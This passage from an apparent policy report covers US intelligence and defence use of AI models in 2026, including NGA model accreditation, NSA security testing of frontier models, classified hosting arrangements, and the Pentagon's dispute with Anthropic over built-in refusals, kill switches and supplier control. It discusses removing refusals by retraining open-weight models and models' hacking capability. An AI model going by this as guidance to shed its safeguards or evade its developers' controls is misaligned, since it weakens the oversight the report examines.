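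It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. Feinberg had allowed the research and engineering branch to adjust the timetable if a step would disrupt service. Harper's report of a conference on 22 September, where Mazol and Stanley both praised the system, does not mention a completed transfer. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the system was under the Pentagon's AI office by November. The office had by then been renamed the Super Intelligence Office because Trump had ordered agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". An anonymous source told Vincent that the Maven Smart System's program director had left the post, and the Pentagon would not say who held it. Day-to-day management has probably moved, but it is unclear from these accounts whether the contracts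 and the authorising role have too.

Officials also disagree about what the government owns. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a Marine Corps message that calls the system a "government-owned, contractor-operated" commercial platform whose data and interfaces belong to the Pentagon. Stanley calls it "Palantir's software-as-a-service product", which would normally mean that the customer pays for access and the company keeps the code. Both descriptions could be accurate if the government owns the data and the connections to other systems while Palantir owns the software.

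A former senior defence official warned DefenseScoop that making Palantir's product the Pentagon's single command-and-control platform "would lock them in for a decade". NGA has some protection, since it says its models can run on other companies' machine-learning platforms and its detections already feed other tools. The military users who plan operations inside Palantir's software would find it much harder to leave.

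### What NGA will not build, and how it checks what others do

Brett Markham, NGA's deputy director, told an industry symposium in Colorado on 3 May 2026 that the agency "neither has the time nor the expertise" to build frontier models, and asked companies to supply them. SpaceWatch.Global's *GEOINT 2026* (2026) quotes only those words and paraphrases the rest. The statement does not rule out NGA building small models that do one job, such as recognising a class of warship.

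Whitworth said in May 2025 that NGA was starting to train "the best industry models" on its own reports. The agency was also running at least three tests of multimodal models, which work with text and images together, so that analysts could ask about a picture in ordinary language. A company's general-purpose model might eventually do some of the work of NGA Maven's specialised models, which would make NGA more dependent on its suppliers.

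The NGA still judges the quality of outside models itself. In September 2024 it launched a pilot called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM, pronounced "A-GAME". According to NGA (2024), accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness" of the way a programme develops and tests its model. This goes further than checking a test score. Suppose a developer trains an aircraft detector on pictures of one airfield and tests it on other pictures of the same airfield. The model may score well because it has learned what that runway looks like, then fail at an airfield it has never seen. To catch this, an assessor has to examine the method as well as the score.

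By May 2025 NGA had written formal criteria and a standard model card, a document that typically records a model's purpose, training and performance. It had accredited two models, one from NGA Maven and one from another intelligence agency, and was inviting others to apply. In 2026 it ran an accreditation campaign for computer-vision models that was due to close on 21 July. Accrediting vision models does little to supply the general-purpose models that Markham said NGA could not build, although SpaceWatch.Global presents the campaign as the immediate way for industry to answer his appeal.

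NGA both developed and evaluated its own Maven model, and an agency under pressure to deliver has reason to be lenient with itself. The launch announcement did not make accreditation a condition of use, or explain whether a model must be accredited again after it is retrained on analysts' corrections. The second omission matters a good deal because the system is supposed to learn from those corrections. Meanwhile, NGA has opened a Rapid Capabilities Office to cut purchasing from years to weeks, and Bredenkamp has said that it will "take more acquisition risk".

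### Protecting and testing AI at the NSA

Unlike NGA Maven, which uses AI to produce intelligence, the NSA's AI Security Center works to secure AI systems. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced it in September 2023. Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says* describes it as a merger of existing work on threats to AI, meant to give national security systems and defence companies more secure products. Nakasone placed it in the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, where the NSA works with private industry and foreign partners, according to SecurityWeek's *National Security Agency is Starting an Artificial Intelligence Security Center*.

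An official account on the 315th Airlift Wing website says the centre is responsible for best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks. Nakasone's successor, General Timothy Haugh, added protecting intellectual property and defending models against misuse. The NSA website now calls the centre the Super Intelligence Security Center.

The NSA published guidance called *Deploying AI Systems Securely* in April 2024. An organisation that installs someone else's model can, without any part in its training, check a digital fingerprint of the file to make sure that nobody has altered it, restrict who can copy the model's parameters, and log what users and connected programs ask it to do. The NSA also tries to protect the companies that make the models. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that Chinese firms were distilling American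 frontier models (training their own models on the American models' answers) on an industrial scale.

Memorandum 11 made the NSA's director partly responsible for writing standard test methods and setting up the joint exchanges for data and models. The AI Security Center already has a role in evaluation, so it would be the natural place for the testing work.

Trump signed a separate executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It directs national security agencies to create classified tests that show when a model's hacking abilities warrant extra scrutiny. The NSA's director decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other offices. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. According to Defense One's *NSA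 wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), the order explicitly rules out a mandatory licensing or approval process.

A company that sees neither the questions nor the scoring of a secret test has no way to show that the NSA made a mistake, and outside researchers cannot repeat the test. The NSA also has an interest of its own, because the abilities that put a model over the threshold are useful for breaking into foreign networks. There is still a reasonable case for secrecy. Attackers could learn from a published test which techniques the government fears most, and developers could train their models to pass it. Participation under the order is voluntary, which limits the harm from a wrong result, provided that officials do not use other powers to punish companies that stay out.

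Public testing may be shrinking at the same time. In a letter of 26 June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a civilian government body, had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. If those reports are accurate, buyers outside the intelligence community will have less independent evidence about the same products.

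The White House told developers in August that the programme would not cover open-weight models. This is a large gap, since a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but not copies that others have downloaded.

### Using AI for intelligence at the NSA

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in late August 2026 that the agency wanted "access to all the models" and intended to make good use of it. He did not say which models the agency already used or which companies it was talking to. According to Defense One, "access" could mean using a model through a service the company controls, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving it for security tests. Only the first two would let the agency use the model for intelligence work. The agency has been trying out Anthropic's Mythos models, according to press reports citing current and former officials.

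The NSA also develops AI itself. General Joshua Rudd, its director, told the House Armed Services Committee that research and development of AI tools is "a constant, not an exception" at the agency. He did not name the tools or say how many rely on a commercial model.

David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, wants AI to "triage so much more" of the intercepted foreign communications and the signals from radar and weapons systems that the agency collects, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). Analysts could then connect separate pieces of information much faster than with methods that take days or weeks. The agency was still looking at this use, and Imbordino gave no results.

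Kosiba said that a person will always have to "double-, triple-check" what the models produce and make sure that the agency complies with the law. Such checks work well on the messages that a model selects in triage, but much less well on those it passes over, which nobody has time to read. The NSA would need to sample the rejected messages regularly to find out what its models miss, much as NGA has to count the launchers that a detector failed to flag.

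The agency is now reorganising around this work. Rudd told staff in September 2026 that five mission centres, for AI, China, cybersecurity, combat support and global intelligence, would replace the existing directorates. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, attributed the plan to anonymous sources, who said Rudd had set a 30-day deadline to carry it out. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, reported that the agency was expected to start the reorganisation in October.

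Matishak's sources could not say what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which houses the AI Security Center. If Rudd moves the security staff into the new AI centre, the people who test companies' models will probably report to the same chief as those who want to use them quickly. If the security staff stay with cybersecurity, they will keep more independence but may learn later which models analysts are adopting.

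## How do commercial models run on classified networks, and who controls them there?

A commercial model on a classified network is usually a copy running in a data centre with no connection to the public internet. The company that trained it normally cannot read analysts' questions or change the copy unless someone carries new files in. But it has already trained the model to refuse some requests, and it decides whether to supply the next version and on what terms. In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this division of control. Two cut-offs followed, and both began with government orders.

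### From the supplier to the analyst

The hosting works in four steps.

1. A cloud company builds data centres for secret or top-secret work and connects them only to government networks. Amazon plans to spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for its government regions, including the secret and top-secret ones, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026).
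2. The provider brings in a copy of the model's parameters, the numbers set by training, along with the software that runs it. Companies say little about how the files cross the gap, but scanned disks and one-way links are common methods. Government officials review the security of the service, which for intelligence work means applying Intelligence Community Directive 503.
3. Analysts' applications query the model inside the same closed network.
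4. When the company releases a better version, the provider has to carry that in too, and officials decide how much of the review to repeat.

Microsoft provided an early example in May 2024, when its isolated version of OpenAI's GPT-4 went live after 18 months of work (Manson, 2024, *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*). About 10,000 people could in theory use it, but the Intelligence Community still had to test and accredit it. According to Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025), its OpenAI service was authorised for top-secret work in January 2025, more than eight months later, and by then offered the newer GPT-4o. The CIA's timeline of seven to ten days for some new models suggests that later versions may arrive much faster.

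Answering a question did not change the isolated GPT-4's parameters, so it could not learn a secret from one analyst and repeat it to another. Microsoft also promises that prompts and answers stay inside its top-secret cloud, where OpenAI cannot see them. Similarly, *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* says that AWS does not keep customers' queries or share them with the companies that made the models. These are suppliers' assurances, but the network's isolation makes them easier to believe.

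The protection weakens if an agency fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on the agency's own material. A copy trained on secret reports may reproduce parts of them, so the agency has to restrict access to that copy as it would to the reports.

### The main deployments

The models below are the ones the companies have named in public. The companies rarely announce upgrades on secret networks, so the agencies may well be using newer versions.

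| Company | Offer for classified work | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI's models, plus tools for running open-source models or the customer's own | Isolated GPT-4 live in May 2024; OpenAI service authorised for top secret in January 2025 |
| Amazon | Models from several makers through one service, Bedrock | Top-secret cloud in January 2025, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet; secret cloud in November 2025, with Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 and Amazon's Nova Lite |
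| Google | Gemini in an isolated version of Google's cloud | Cloud authorised for top secret in April 2024, and for the Pentagon's secret work in May 2025 |
| OpenAI | Its own cloud service, under a direct agreement with the Pentagon | Agreement in February 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude, through Amazon and Palantir | Excluded from Pentagon systems since March 2026, with reported exceptions |

Microsoft's OpenAI service was authorised at every US classification level by April 2025 (Microsoft, 2025). C# Corner's *Microsoft Advances AI Capabilities in Azure* (2026) reports that Microsoft announced a further expansion in its secret and top-secret clouds in January 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025) gives the dates for Amazon's secret cloud.

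A model authorised for classified networks is not necessarily in use there. Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* covers the authorisation of the company's isolated cloud, and Palmer (2025), a Google vice-president, announced the later approval for secret Pentagon data. Constellation Research's *Google Public Sector lands new clearances for Gemini* then reported that Gemini itself was cleared at both the Secret and Top Secret levels. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips* reported, based on anonymous sources, that Google was still negotiating with the Pentagon over putting Gemini in classified settings.

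On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to deploy their technology on its secret and top-secret networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop reported in *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) that it was unclear which of them already had full authorisation. The list is less varied than its length suggests because some of the companies mainly supply infrastructure. Two months later, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information" about contractual limits on misuse.

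### Different terms for the same model

An agency can get a company's model on different terms depending on who sells it. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that it had initially held off on a contract for classified deployment because its safeguards were not ready. By then, Microsoft had been offering OpenAI's models in a top-secret cloud for a year.

OpenAI's direct agreement keeps the company closely involved. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Pentagon, OpenAI says it retains "full discretion" over its safety software. This includes classifiers, smaller models that screen requests or answers, which OpenAI can update. OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances also work alongside the government. OpenAI says this arrangement lets it check independently that nobody crosses its limits, which implies that it can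 see some information about how people use the model. Microsoft's promise that OpenAI cannot see prompts may therefore not apply to the direct service.

The Pentagon also told OpenAI that its intelligence agencies, "like the NSA", would not use the service without a new agreement. The wording appears to cover NGA too. OpenAI did not say whether this restriction affects models that the agencies buy through Microsoft.

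An open-weight model gives the agency much more control, because the agency can download the parameters, keep the copy for as long as it likes and retrain it to stop refusing certain requests. The agency also takes on work that a supplier would otherwise do, such as correcting faults and testing each change. Microsoft's top-secret cloud can run such models, so an agency may own its copy and still rent the servers.

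### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic's models were already in wide use when the dispute began. Anthropic said the Pentagon and other national security agencies used them for purposes including intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. But its contracts barred mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a system could choose and attack a target without a human decision.

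In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, a finding that restricts use of a supplier's products in national security systems. Three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days (by 2 September).

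ASIS International, a security professionals' association, cited an estimate that removing Claude from Pentagon systems would take at least three months. Staff would have to reconfigure the data going into the new models and check that those models worked as expected. They would also have to rethink how they shared data with the Intelligence Community, which used Claude widely.

Hegseth made two designations under different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction against one designation in March, according to Lawfare. In August the court found that this designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

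In the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The case concerns a 2018 law that defines supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way. The majority held that this left the Pentagon reasonably unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

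The central question is whether an openly declared restriction can be treated like sabotage. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the Pentagon may choose its contractors, but argues that Congress wrote the law against hostile actors who intend harm. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had failed to consider less drastic measures. The majority did not require a hostile motive. Its reading could reach well beyond Anthropic, since OpenAI also builds in safeguards and kept control of its safety software. Unlike Anthropic, however, OpenAI accepted a contract for "all lawful purposes", which the Pentagon considered essential.

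The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The California court found retaliation, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation. Each ruling concerns a separate designation, so the California ruling does not lift the exclusion that the appeals court upheld.

Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on a small sample of three major cases since 2018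 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### What Anthropic can change after delivery

In response to the security concern, Anthropic says it loses control of a model once the Pentagon deploys it. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, wrote in a court filing that the company had "never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working" or to alter how it functioned in military operations (*Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War*, 2026). In April the company told the appeals court that it could not see how the Pentagon used a deployed model and had no "kill switch" (Axios, *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings*, 2026). The Pentagon could also test each model before deploying it.

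The same April brief, as quoted in torre.news' *Anthropic issues military AI ‘kill switch’ warning*, describes the deployed model as "static" and says Anthropic cannot push "undisclosed or unsanctioned changes" to it. Anthropic can still offer updates openly, and an agency that declines them will be left with an ageing model.

This is a good answer to the fear of remote sabotage and fits how isolated hosting works, but it does not address refusals that Anthropic trained into the model before delivery. The company trains Claude on general principles as well as specific prohibitions, so nobody can list in advance every request it will refuse. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. Testing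 can reduce that uncertainty but not remove it, for Claude or any other large language model, so unpredictability alone is a weak reason to exclude one supplier.

### How the NSA kept Mythos and then lost some of it

The NSA is part of the Pentagon, yet it reportedly kept using Anthropic's most powerful models. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cites two anonymous sources on the agency's use of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 organisations because of its hacking ability. In August, current and former officials told the New York Times that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defences of US military networks. Defense One, relaying the report, said the agency was also evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

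If these accounts are accurate, the Pentagon made exceptions for Anthropic while calling the company a security risk in court. The two positions are not quite contradictory, since a refusal does far less harm during an experiment than during a military operation. But the exceptions undercut the idea that any use of Anthropic's models was too dangerous.

In June 2026, parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to the newer Mythos 5, this time because of the government's own export-control action. The security company DoControl's *Anthropic’s Fable Shutdown* (2026) describes a directive that required Anthropic to block foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic responded by disabling Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, worldwide. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) dates the action to 12 June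 and the models' return to 1 July. If the NSA's access followed the same dates, the interruption lasted 19 days.

Anthropic's statement that it had no kill switch was about models deployed inside Pentagon systems, so the episode does not necessarily disprove it. The affected NSA teams may have been using a service on servers that Anthropic or a cloud provider controlled. That would also explain why only parts of the agency lost access, although officials have not described the arrangement.

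In April, the CIA's Michael Ellis argued for using several suppliers and warned against "the whims of a single company", Government Executive reported, though he did not name Anthropic. By then the White House had ordered all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools, so the CIA faced pressure to change suppliers even though the Pentagon's designation did not apply to it. Using several suppliers would protect the agency from one company's decision, but much less from a government order covering several of them.

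### Would the proposed remedies have worked?

Memorandum 11, which Trump signed a week before the export-control action, is meant to limit suppliers' power. Section 2(c) directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can prevent the use of a system the agencies depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. An isolated copy already meets much of this requirement, but a company can physically switch off a service that runs on its own servers, whatever the contract promises.

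It is less clear whether the clause forbids built-in refusals. A model that refuses a task prevents that use, but it is behaving as it did when the agency accepted it. OpenAI's classifier updates raise a similar problem, since an update that blocks new kinds of request could count as a material modification and need approval. The clause covers only companies and adversaries, so it would not have stopped the government from interrupting the NSA's work in June.

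Section 3(b) also requires officials to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. Officials can terminate for default, which treats the supplier as having failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The rule covers subcontractors, so a company cannot avoid it by selling through Palantir or a cloud provider. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is narrower than that, because a single refusal to sign a contract is not obviously a repeated pattern.

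Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year when national security requires it, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. Breaking Defense linked this provision to the NSA's use of Mythos. But the NSA was using the model before the memorandum existed, so its original permission must have come from somewhere else. A waiver would let such work continue, but a team planning a multiyear project would have to allow for losing the model after a year.

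Several suppliers, open-weight models and in-house models, all of which the memorandum allows, would have helped to different degrees.

| Interruption | Several suppliers | An open-weight model | An in-house model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude refuses a task | Would help if another model accepts it | Would probably help after retraining | Would help with narrow tasks |
| Pentagon orders Claude's removal, March 2026 | Would shorten the disruption | Would avoid it for work already using the model | Would avoid it for narrow tasks |
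| Parts of the NSA lose Mythos 5, June 2026 | Would help only if a comparable model stayed available | Would preserve access, probably to a weaker model | Unlikely to match Mythos |

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and that the department now had both proprietary and open-source suppliers. Using several suppliers is a sensible precaution for ordinary summarising or translation, provided staff test the alternatives before they need them.

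The Mythos case is harder because the NSA wanted that model for its unusual hacking ability. OpenAI and other developers have since produced models with similar skills, so a second supplier would be more useful now than when Mythos first appeared. An open-weight model on the NSA's own servers would have remained available after the June action, but it would probably have been a poor substitute for Mythos.

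An in-house model gives an agency the most control over refusals and updates, but it is a realistic safeguard only for narrow jobs. NGA, for example, has said that it cannot build a frontier model. An agency that runs its own model in Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud still depends on that company for the servers.
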